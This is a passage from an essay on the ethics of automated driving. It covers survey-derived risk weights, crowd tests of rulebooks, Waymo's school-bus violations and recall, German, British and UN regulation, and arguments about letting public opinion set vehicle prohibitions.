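| A | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

Because the average risk is the same, anyone who picks A must care more about preventing the worst injury than about equality. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and a program finds the combination that best fits all nine answers.

The survey had 247 participants, excluding people who had clicked through too quickly. About 80% were men, and most were German and in their twenties. On average, they gave a weight of 53.5% to the average risk, 34.7% to the worst injury and 11.7% to equality, but individuals differed widely. In the cyclist example, these average weights give the closer path 2.07 points and the other 2.14, a difference of about 3%, so the car now stays closer to her instead of taking the other path, as it did with equal weights.

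The weight on the worst injury has a different effect in the planner than it had in the survey. In the survey, an injury of 0.7 counted slightly more than one of 0.6. In real traffic, injuries are severe but very unlikely, so J_M would far outweigh the other terms if the planner used it unchanged. The planner therefore raises the worst injury to a power that reduces it to the size of ordinary risks. If that power were 22, an injury of 0.6 would count as about 0.00001 and an injury of 0.7 would count about 30 times as much, a difference that participants who chose to protect the worst-off person never agreed to.

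The survey also can't determine the maximum acceptable risk, which is the part of this planner closest to an absolute prohibition. Participants had to choose one of the two options every time, even if they thought that nobody should face an 80% chance of injury. Their answers can set weights, but the maximum has to come from another source.

### A crowd of drivers checks the rules

Researchers can also involve the public by showing people examples of driving and asking what they think. For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues at Motional, a company developing self-driving cars, made 576 simulated clips of a car driving through 92 traffic scenarios. They recruited 65 online workers, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, to watch pairs of clips of the same scenario and pick the more reasonable driving. The workers made 40,560 choices covering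 1,682 pairs.

Experts wrote and ranked the 14 rules without seeing the public's answers. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians came first and avoiding other vehicles second, while staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit were near the bottom. The public's answers therefore served only to test the experts' priorities. Even so, the experiment connects public judgement to a planner's rules more closely than most, because people judged whole manoeuvres instead of rating statements or choosing between victims.

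The rulebook could rank all but 118 of the pairs, and it matched the crowd's overall ranking on 78.9% of those it could rank. The typical worker agreed with that ranking 84.1% of the time. Helou and colleagues then used a simple model trained on the answers to fill the gaps in the rulebook. The combination matched the crowd on 86.8% of pairs where more than nine in ten workers had agreed, and on 57.4% of the most evenly split ones. Getting more than one in eight of the clear cases wrong is a more serious problem than the low score on the evenly split pairs, which is not very worrying because there was hardly a public judgement to match.

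Particular pairs showed where the experts' rules needed work.

| Choice between | Workers' answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Passing much too close to a vehicle on the right, or straying slightly onto the wrong side of the road | All 14 preferred straying | A small breach of a higher rule should sometimes give way |
| Changing lane to keep away from a pedestrian off the road, or not changing lane | All 14 preferred not changing lane | The required gap may be too large |
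| Passing a pedestrian in the road slowly, or much faster with a smaller breach of the clearance rule | 33 of 34 preferred the slower pass | The required gap should grow more with speed |
| Hitting a vehicle or hitting a pedestrian | 29 of 34 preferred hitting the vehicle | The experts' ranking was right |

The first pair of clips matters most for a hard constraint on crossing the centre line. The rulebook ranked driving on the correct side of the road above keeping clear of a vehicle on the right, so it rated the clip in which the car squeezed past as better. None of the 14 workers preferred that clip, though some of them might well have agreed in a questionnaire that "a car must never drive on the wrong side of the road". Helou and colleagues suggest letting the planner ignore breaches below a threshold, which researchers could estimate from data like the workers' choices between clips.

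The method has limits as a source of prohibitions. Workers chose the more reasonable of two clips, but they could have found both unacceptable. The car broke four rules per clip on average, and only about 4% of clips contained no breach. The scenes had good weather and no bicycles or traffic lights, and some clips did not show clearly whether the car had hit anything.

Building a whole rulebook this way would be difficult. Fourteen rules give 91 pairs to rank, and the 200 rules that Censi and colleagues thought a state like Massachusetts would need give 19,900. Helou and colleagues expect software to search for the ranking that best fits the data. Several of them also worked on the controller of Xiao and colleagues, which drives according to ranked rules. If they put a ranking corrected by the crowd into that controller and showed people the results, the public could both influence how the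 vehicle drives and judge its driving.

### Planners that learn

Helou and colleagues also trained models to learn the priorities directly from the crowd. The most accurate model they report in detail, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees), matched the crowd's ranking on 82.3% of pairs, better than the experts' rulebook. A weighted sum of rule breaches, with weights fitted much as in a choice experiment, matched the crowd's ranking on 79.1%.

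Both learned models nevertheless ranked hitting the pedestrian as preferable to hitting the vehicle, in the same pair where 29 of 34 workers had chosen the opposite. About 14% of the training pairs involved a collision, so the training data included many examples. But the models were trained to be right on average, so a grave error counted no more than a trivial one. The experts' rulebook cannot make this error because it always ranks a collision with a pedestrian as the worst outcome. Helou and colleagues say this arguably makes the rulebook better than the random forest, despite its lower accuracy.

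A designer can instead keep the prohibition separate from the planner's task. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021) gives a planner an ordinary task and adds an ethical theory as a constraint on how it carries out that task. The theories include divine command theory, virtue ethics and prima facie duties, which are duties that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. In driving simulations, the planner found the best behaviour that met the chosen moral requirements. This shows that the mathematics works, but the planner can guarantee compliance only within its own model of the road, so the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian the model leaves out.

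Language models can read traffic law as written, whereas programmers who encode it as if-then rules struggle with ambiguous wording and regional differences. But a model that reads a rule does not necessarily follow it, as GPT-4.1's inconsistent choices in the *CARE-Drive* experiments showed. A safer design would let the model propose manoeuvres and have a separate program reject the forbidden ones.

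Tests of planners with ethical constraints should count avoidable and unavoidable breaches separately. Suppose a planner breaks a constraint in 20 of 1,000 scenes. If it had no compliant option in any of the 20, every breach was unavoidable. If it had one in 15 of them, the planner is failing to enforce the constraint. The overall breach rate is 2% in both cases.

### What a simulator takes for granted

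A simulator usually gives the planner everyone's exact position, but a real car has to estimate positions from its sensors. Geisslinger and his colleagues included uncertainty about where people would go next, but not the chance that the car had failed to detect someone. Any cap on risk would therefore allow more risk on a real road than in their tests. The other road users in the tests also didn't react to the car, whereas a real driver might brake when it pulled out, and a real cyclist might swerve.

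Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a related problem with physical tests, which use dummies in place of pedestrians. Engineers could tune a vehicle to respond to the standard dummy, but it might still fail to respond to people dressed differently. The researchers conclude that testers must prove that their artificial situations represent real ones, or good test results will do little for safety on the road. Testers who use simulated pedestrians must also prove that these represent real people.

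Two thousand scenarios are far too few to check a strict cap on risk. Even if none ended in a collision, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true collision rate was below about 1 in 670 scenarios. Testers can find faults faster with handmade dangerous scenarios, but cannot tell from them how often those faults would occur in ordinary traffic.

Simulation is an especially poor check on estimates of harm. If the harm formula underestimates the severity of cyclists' injuries by half, the planner will take too many risks near them. A simulator that scores crashes with the same formula will repeat the error, so the planner will appear to be doing well. Researchers need records of real crashes to find the error. Even an accurate formula is limited to what the car can observe, and the car usually cannot tell how many people are in an oncoming vehicle.

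It is easier to find out whether the public would endorse the resulting driving. The people who answered Geisslinger's nine questions saw percentages and shaded figures, so they could not judge from the questions how a car with weights based on their answers would pass a cyclist. Researchers could show clips from the ethical and selfish planners to a representative sample, as Helou and colleagues did with their drivers, and also ask whether the car should have been allowed to drive that way at all, which neither team asked.

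## Vehicles on the road and the rules that bind them

A company that runs vehicles on public roads has to make sure they keep obeying its prohibitions through software updates and many thousands of repetitions. The American rule against passing a stopped school bus is a good test of whether it can. Hardly anyone disputes the rule, and a car can almost always obey it by staying where it is. If the company's vehicles still break this rule, they will probably do worse with more controversial prohibitions.

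### The school-bus rule

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. In Texas, the rule applies to traffic in both directions, except for oncoming drivers separated from the bus by a median or an unpaved strip. Drivers must wait until the bus moves off, its lights stop flashing or its driver signals that it is safe to go, according to FOX 7 Austin's *TxDOT urges drivers to reduce speeds, eliminate distractions near campuses*.

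The rule against passing a stopped school bus is about as simple as traffic rules get, but to follow it, a planner still needs to know whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus, whether its signals are on and whether the road is divided.

On 22 September 2025, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. The car had no safety operator on board. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which describes the manoeuvre. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

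Waymo vehicles broke school bus safety rules mostly in Austin, Texas, where cameras recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations. Waymo says that none of the incidents under investigation led to a collision.

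The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. This would have prevented the cars from illegally passing school buses at those times without relying on them to detect when to stop. Waymo refused, saying a software update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

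### A priority in the wrong order

Waymo described the main fault in a filing to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software has features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In some encounters, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus determined that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

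These features had caused no such trouble until Waymo released new software on 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The new software changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do, and it sometimes wrongly identified its own car as being in the way.

A simple lexical ranking shows how a change in prediction could have this effect. Suppose the first penalty in each pair is 1 if the car blocks a priority vehicle, and the second is 1 if it passes a bus whose signals are on. These penalties are invented. Waymo has not disclosed whether its planner uses a ranking, weights or something else.

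| What the software predicts | Costs of staying | Costs of driving on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bus intends to stay where it is | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | Stay |
| The bus is waiting for the car to move | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Drive on |

The ranking is wrong in both rows, but it does no harm until the prediction changes. An engineer testing the older software could have seen it obey the rule every time and missed the mistake. Tests could miss the same kind of mistake with a prohibition taken from a survey, so a company would need to repeat them after every update, including updates to parts of the software unrelated to ethics.

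Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. According to the filing, the software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over "appropriately remaining stationary" for a school bus with its signals on. In the example, this means swapping the two costs, so staying scores (0, 1), driving on scores (1, 0), and the car stays. Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, but nobody had to bring a car in because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them.

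The wrong priority can't explain all 19 of the district's violations in Austin. Waymo attributed 12 citations to it, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven violations had another cause, or one that Waymo had not established.

### When the car asked a person

The violations continued after the fix. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, a district official complained that on 1 December a car passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

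The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot enforce safety rules. Its report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that met a school bus coming the other way on 12 January. The road had no median, so the car was required to stop, and it was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

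This looks like a different kind of failure from the one Waymo had fixed. The car did not put courtesy ahead of the law, and it stayed still until it got an answer. A person misread the signals. The preliminary findings do not establish what the car's sensors had detected or why it requested help.

A hard constraint such as "Never pass a school bus with active signals" would not have helped if the software treated the remote agent's answer as fact, because the rule permits a car to pass any bus whose signals the software has marked as off. Waymo could add a second constraint that prevents remote agents from telling a car to go while its cameras show an extended stop arm, though they could still tell it to wait. Some cars would then get stuck behind buses with broken equipment, but that seems acceptable near children.

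Recognition was apparently a wider concern. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo and the school district met in December to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. Waymo brought two cars to the four-hour session, and the district brought seven buses from different manufacturers. The district had two or three more violations afterwards, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

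A car could also see the signals and rank its aims correctly but still misinterpret the law, for example by treating a painted turning lane as a median. Neither Waymo in its filing nor the NTSB in its preliminary findings blamed a mistake of this kind, but NHTSA wanted to know about the possibility. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked when a Waymo car may pass a stopped school bus, what criteria the software and the remote staff use, whether the approach varies by location, and why Waymo believes it complies with each state's law.

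### How reliable is reliable enough

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. According to The Straits Times, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. These later incidents may have had other causes, as the one on 12 January apparently did, so the inquiry does not establish that the fix failed.

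The district's published figures give a different impression, with 19 violations by 14 November and only five more by mid-January. The regulator's count covers a longer period and may include incidents that no school district reported. The count also doesn't show whether the cars got worse, because that depends on how many stopped buses they encountered before and after the fix. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

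Waymo has given only a rough figure for how often its cars encounter school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that they safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If this meant 3,000 a week in the autumn of 2025, the fleet would have had about 37,000 encounters over the twelve or so weeks in which Austin recorded its 19 violations. Even with no violations in other cities, it would have failed about once in 2,000 encounters. Most engineers would be pleased with a success rate of 99.95% on a hard recognition task, but this rule is supposed to have no exceptions, and Waymo's cars broke it in Austin about once every four and a half days.

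Failures this rare are hard to find by testing, so in practice the real test of such a rule is service on public roads. If the two cars in the December session had met a bus 100 times between them, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure each time, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no failures. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate had fallen below 1 in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation, or ten weeks of service at the assumed rate of encounters.

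Peña also said Waymo was confident that its cars performed better than human drivers around school buses, and noted that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. Human drivers also meet far more buses, however, so that total doesn't show whether they break the law at a higher rate. The incident of 12 January does lend the claim some support. Six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them were ordinary passenger vehicles. Four of those five passed before the agent answered the Waymo's question, so a car that only matched the drivers around it would also have broken the law.

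A fleet can meet the standard of "better than people", however, and still fail the standard of "never". It may also respond differently to enforcement. Pickford, speaking for the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket has no effect on a fleet until engineers find the cause of the violation and change the software, although a successful change then corrects every car at once.

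Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket. The first event that Waymo traced to the wrong priority, which it found by monitoring its own cars, led to no citation.

### Germany's rules on property and personal characteristics

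Traffic laws such as the school-bus rule were written for human drivers. Germany also has rules about the choices a vehicle makes in an unavoidable crash. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport minister published twenty rules for automated driving, two of which apply directly to a planner's scores.

Rule 7 gives human life the highest priority when harm is unavoidable. Within the limits of the technology, the vehicle must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. This lexical priority of people over animals and property would rule out the result in the earlier example of survey-based weights, where the weight given to toppling a lamp post led a car to favour letting someone get hurt.

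Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, so software may not use this information to choose between them. The rule also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Offsetting victims and reducing injuries are hard to separate in software, because a goal function that minimises expected injuries offsets victims whether or not its designers think of it that way.

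The commission's rules were advice, but Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made some of them binding through section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. That section requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If every option would harm some legally protected interest, the system must take account of the importance of each interest, with human life ranked highest. If every option would endanger a human life, the system must not give any life more or less weight because of personal characteristics.

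The statute is narrower than the commission's text. It doesn't list the characteristics or repeat the ban on offsetting victims. Its ban on weighting applies where lives are in danger, so it doesn't clearly cover a choice between breaking one person's arm and breaking another's. Because the statute restricts only the weighting of lives, the prediction software can still account for how a child is likely to move.

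Experts in law, philosophy, engineering and other fields wrote the commission's text, and parliament passed the statute. Neither came from a survey. Surveys have since found wide support for ignoring sex, fitness and status, but the German rules on age are stricter than some evidence about public opinion would justify. The European Union nevertheless included a similar ban on using personal characteristics in its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. It also required that protecting people outside the vehicle not come second to protecting those inside, which is close to Reed's red line on equal protection.

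Checking whether a car follows these rules is much harder than checking whether it stops for a school bus. A bus camera can record a violation of the Texas law, but an inspector would have to examine the software or test it with matched scenes to find a banned weight. Crashes in which the weights would matter are so rare that a faulty system could run for years without anyone noticing.

The same section of the German law has a more practical provision for ordinary traffic. A vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal-risk state, for example by stopping safely. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a remote human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse any that would endanger people. In the Austin incident, a check like this might have stopped the car from acting on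 the agent's answer, if its sensors had recognised the danger.

### Limits on risk in British and United Nations rules

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, "safely and legally". The Act defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. It therefore allows some risk of infractions, but gives no number for what is acceptable. A failure rate of one in 2,000 might be acceptable for briefly touching a white line but not for driving past children getting off a bus.

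A separate document, the Statement of Safety Principles, is meant to guide these judgements. The Act requires ministers to write it so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and improve road safety in Great Britain. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

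Consultation has had more influence in Britain than in Germany. The Act grew out of the Law Commissions' review, whose consultation produced the disagreements described earlier about speeding and mounting the pavement. Ministers must also consult representative organisations about the principles, but the Act does not require them to survey a representative sample of the public.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. An active system must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in and must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. These qualifications make the ban on collisions possible to obey, since a system is excused when another driver hits the car without warning. They also leave testing authorities to decide what a system should have foreseen.

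The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a general regulation for automated driving systems. Government delegations and industry experts drafted it around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Audits of the manufacturer and reports from vehicles in service support the safety case. The United States has not joined the 1958 agreement under which Regulation No. 157 applies, so that regulation did not bind Waymo's cars in Austin.

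### What developers disclose

Developers disclose very little about the ethical weights or hard rules in their planners. Research teams at nuTonomy and Motional published the structure of their rulebooks, and the computer-vision company Mobileye went further in 2017 with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas intended to stop a car from causing a collision. The best known gives the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead:

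d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Here v is the car's speed, w is the speed of the vehicle ahead and ρ is the car's response time. The car may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The vehicle ahead brakes at a rate of at most c.

Suppose both vehicles travel at 50 km/h, ρ is one second, and a, b and c are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The car must then stay about 34 metres back. If the designer assumes that the vehicle ahead will brake at no more than 6 instead of 8, the distance falls to about 30 metres. Anyone can inspect the formula, but the margin depends on assumptions about other drivers, which a regulator would also need to know.

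Waymo's recall filing is unusually revealing by comparison because the company named two aims and acknowledged which one came first. But it disclosed that order only after its cars had broken the law, and it did not publish the rest of the ranking. Someone who had answered a survey about school buses could not have found out beforehand that the software sometimes prioritized getting out of the way.

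NHTSA's December letter required Waymo to explain how its software made decisions in each incident, supply video showing the paths the software had planned and the movements it had predicted, and list every relevant design change since March 2020. Waymo could owe up to $27,874 per violation per day if it did not answer promptly and fully.

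## Arguments over letting public judgement bind a vehicle

When Waymo's software put moving out of a school bus's way ahead of waiting for it, nobody outside the company had agreed to that order. People who want the public to set a vehicle's prohibitions can argue against leaving such choices to companies as follows:

1. Vehicles impose risk on people who did not choose it.
2. Rules for imposing that risk need public legitimacy, so the public must have a part in making them.
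3. Surveys reveal what the affected public judges.
4. Therefore, if a large majority says that a vehicle must never do something, the law should forbid it.

Each premise is open to dispute, and the conclusion needs more than the three premises supply.

### Risk that nobody chose

A cyclist does not choose the software in the car behind her, but she does not choose a human driver's temperament either, and she will face less risk than before if automated vehicles turn out to be safer. It may therefore seem odd to demand a special say over automated vehicles.

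The best reply is that a company's settings replace the separate habits of thousands of drivers, and can shift risk from one group to another across a whole fleet. Hölzer (2025), who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote his article in *Enter Technico* as a doctoral candidate, warns that a fall in total crashes could hide a shift of danger from people in vehicles to people outside them. If automation cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 70, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose from 40 to 45, those two groups would still have reason to complain.

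The philosopher Hubert Etienne goes further and argues that automation would save different people, not more people. Rigley (2022) summarises Etienne's paper under the same title, *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, and finds this part less compelling. Etienne borrows the idea from Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which concerns people who would never have existed if others had acted differently. Road users exist either way, and 70 deaths are fewer than 100 regardless of who dies. Still, someone killed by an automated vehicle might have survived if humans had been driving, so it is reasonable to ask who made the vehicle's rules and how.

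### Legitimacy without a survey

Legitimacy does not by itself require surveys. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) argue in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that a policy in a liberal democracy is legitimate only if the public has a role in shaping it. Electing lawmakers counts as such a role, even if most voters dislike the resulting law. By that standard, Germany's ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics is legitimate although no survey produced it. A rule copied from a questionnaire without parliamentary debate might be less legitimate.

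Defenders of surveys can answer that elections reveal too little about public views on details such as overtaking gaps, because people rarely choose a party for its policy on them. Savulescu and colleagues also think that when legislators are still choosing a policy, public preference for an option counts in its favour, though other reasons can outweigh it.

*Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, by the philosopher Paulo and the legal scholar Kirchmair (2025), makes a fuller case for letting the public decide. According to Hölzer's review, they think morality lies neither in academic theory alone nor simply in what most laypeople believe. They agree with the political philosopher David Miller that a theory meant to guide action must be accessible to the people who have to act on it. They therefore think philosophers should help the public decide by formulating principles, working out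 their implications and criticising them. An earlier chapter by Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, concluded that public preferences matter for regulation despite the limits of the Moral Machine's method.

The bioethicist John Harris would give public preferences no weight. Savulescu and colleagues quote him calling the Moral Machine work "useless" and say he finds it outrageous to settle who dies by sampling preferences. They reply that moral theory cannot simply replace those preferences, because the theories conflict. Utilitarians would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, some deontologists would refuse, and a strict egalitarian would toss a coin. Philosophers also rely on intuitions about cases, and framing seems to affect theirs too. Savulescu and colleagues warn that using only philosophers' intuitions would risk "the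 tyranny of the unusual few". This is a good reply to anyone who wants philosophers to decide, but Harris could accept it and still object to deciding by counting preferences.

### Answers without reasons

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Noothigattu and colleagues, proposes the most direct way to turn survey answers into a car's behaviour. They used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine users to estimate how much weight each user gave to each feature of a dilemma. They then averaged the weights, and a car would choose whichever outcome scored highest under that average.

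Etienne objects that the users were disproportionately tech-savvy, and that nobody can be sure their clicks reflected what they thought was right. His more fundamental objection is that they were reacting rather than reasoning. "Aggregating individual uninformed beliefs", he writes, "does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". According to *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the University of Oxford's announcement of a talk by him, theories of computational social choice (methods for combining many people's preferences by algorithm) pose a great danger to democracies.

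In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that using trolley-style dilemmas to validate a machine's decisions misapplies thought experiments and misunderstands what dilemmas are for. Paulo and Kirchmair defend the dilemmas as a way to isolate a moral issue from the complications of real accidents. But they also advise policymakers that regulation must take probabilities into account, although, as Hölzer points out, they set probabilities aside when defending the dilemmas.

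Etienne's complaint about reasoning applies less to surveys that give people information and time, or to workshops like Reed's. But it matters a great deal for prohibitions, because engineers need to know the reasons for a rule to apply it. Suppose 85% of people say that a car must never mount the pavement. Engineers can't tell from that figure whether the car may use an empty pavement to let an ambulance through. Perhaps it could if people are worried about pedestrians, but not if they want pavements kept free of cars altogether.

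He also argues that responsibility breaks down when a machine applies ethical rules, because a machine is not a moral agent. This seems less worrying when the rule is an explicit prohibition. The legislators who adopted it and the company that implemented it remain answerable, much as legislators are for a speed limit and a manufacturer is for a faulty speedometer.

### From what people believe to what is right

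Even a perfect survey yields only facts about what people think. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises the worry that any method of combining preferences commits the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of drawing a moral conclusion from facts alone. One could answer that following the combined preferences maximises utility, but this adds a utilitarian premise that many people reject. Noothigattu and colleagues claimed only that their system could make "credible" decisions.

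The argument from legitimacy withstands this objection better because it starts with a moral premise about how to make rules that impose risk. The survey therefore doesn't have to prove that crossing the line is wrong, just as a vote can set a 50 km/h limit without proving that driving at 51 is immoral. But the conclusion is also weaker. Public support can give a rule authority but cannot show that the rule is correct, and a rule with authority may still violate somebody's rights.

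Savulescu and colleagues give public opinion somewhat more weight. They think an intuition can partly justify a moral view, especially if people in different cultures share it, but not if it comes from prejudice. Peter Singer, whom they quote, would rather disregard such intuitions, since many probably derive from discarded religions and customs from the distant past. If he is right, near-universal agreement that a car must never do something is no evidence that doing it is wrong, though the agreement could still matter for legitimacy.

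### What a majority can do to a minority

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* gives the example of a culture that values members of an ethnic minority less. If designers copied its preferences, they would build the bias into every vehicle. Savulescu and colleagues cite studies in which some people discriminated by race, class or disability.

Forbidding every option except one amounts to ordering that option, so prohibitions are not necessarily safer than weights, even though they only remove options. Suppose 85% of a city's residents live in districts that want self-driving cars kept off their side streets. If they vote to ban the cars there, the cars have to use the streets where the other 15% live.

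Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what happens to a minority when designers average people's weights. In their model, the population has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Each group's weights form an arrow in space, and the angle between the arrows, φ, measures disagreement, from 0° (none) to 180° (complete opposition). If the possible outcomes are equally likely to lie in any direction, the groups disagree on a share φ/180° of choices. The averaged arrow points somewhere between the two, at an angle ψ from the majority's:

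tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

Here α is the minority's share of the population, and the minority wins a fraction ψ/φ of the disputed cases. So a 30% minority wins 28% of disputes when the angle φ is 60°, 26% when it is 90° and 13% when it is 150°. The minority wins the smallest share of disputes when the groups disagree most, even though everyone answers honestly.

Dishonest answers make this worse, because the majority can exaggerate its weights just enough to pull the average back to where it wants it, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that at any point where neither group gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. No such point exists if the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size. Members of a group do not have to coordinate, but they must know the groups' sizes and where the average lies, and people who answer one online survey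 rarely know either. Campaigners could work out both if governments published the weights and renewed them every few years.

Other methods of combining weights also have faults. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie in this model, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone answers honestly. Using one randomly chosen person's weights also removes the incentive to lie and gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of getting its way, but it lets one person decide how the whole fleet behaves.

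If a prohibition needs 80% support, any group larger than 20% can block it and so avoid being outvoted. But a small group cannot obtain a prohibition without support from nearly 80% of everyone else. Blind pedestrians, for example, might need a rule that cars never creep forward at a crossing, and the rule would fail if a quarter of sighted people opposed it as inconvenient. Such protection has to come from rights, because a survey is unlikely to provide it.

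Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker for cases that public preferences and moral theories leave unsettled. Their example is age, because studies disagree about whether the public wants vehicles to favour the young. Kantian ethics forbids distinguishing people by age, while utilitarianism tends to favour the young because they have more life ahead of them. They use the human right to equality to break the tie, concluding that vehicles should ignore age. Hölzer observes that this may only repeat the Kantian conclusion with more legal authority. He adds that a tie-breaker can rule out unacceptable policies without choosing among the rest.

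Another problem is that the procedure uses human rights only as a tie-breaker, when the other considerations are divided. But a minority most needs protection when the public is united against it. It would be safer to check the public's prohibitions against human rights first, and consider only those that pass.

Paulo and Kirchmair think their book's most important finding may be that most people want to protect the larger group. They cite Bigman and Gray's study, reporting that 81.6% of participants preferred to save as many lives as possible when they could also choose equal treatment, which 17.9% chose. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and thinks Paulo and Kirchmair reversed the two figures. If so, a regulator who relied on the book could have acted in the public's name to bind vehicles to a rule that about four-fifths of those participants had not chosen.

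### Deliberation as a filter

Savulescu and colleagues want to use public opinion without simply obeying it. Their procedure, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, adapts John Rawls's idea that people should adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. Researchers first collect the public's judgements and screen out those that depend on a question's wording, passing mood or an unrepresentative sample. Where possible, groups such as citizens' juries discuss the issues. Policymakers, with help from ethicists, lawyers, scientists and laypeople, then compare the remaining judgements with the main moral theories and recommend a policy. The recommendation goes through the ordinary democratic process, so no survey result binds a vehicle directly.

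A public judgement gains support when several ethical theories agree with it. Savulescu and colleagues applied this test to the Moral Machine's findings, using Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and contractualism (which asks what people would choose if they did not know which person in the situation they would be). All three theories reject preferring women to men, so the test rules out that preference however popular it is. Utilitarianism and contractualism both support saving the greater number, as the public does, so that preference has a strong claim to shape policy. Savulescu and colleagues say that preferences based on age and disability need further deliberation, and admit that they have no ready recipe for cases where some theories support a widespread judgement and others reject it.

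Their screening was probably too lenient. They judged the Moral Machine data fairly robust, partly because written and pictorial versions gave the same results. But Bigman and Gray had shown the year before that offering an equal-treatment option changed most people's answers about whether to spare men or women. The preference for women should therefore have failed the first check, before anyone consulted a moral theory. The result also depends on who chooses the theories, since a committee that added another framework might keep different preferences.

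The procedure could still improve one of Reed's red lines, that vehicles should not take risks to save time. No plausible version of the three theories would forbid every risk. A utilitarian would accept small risks to save a lot of time. A contractualist, not knowing whether they would be the cyclist or the passenger, would accept a little risk in order to travel. A Kantian would object to seriously endangering the cyclist for someone else's convenience. All three could probably accept a cap on the risk to any one person, though they would disagree about how high it should be.

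### When every manoeuvre is forbidden

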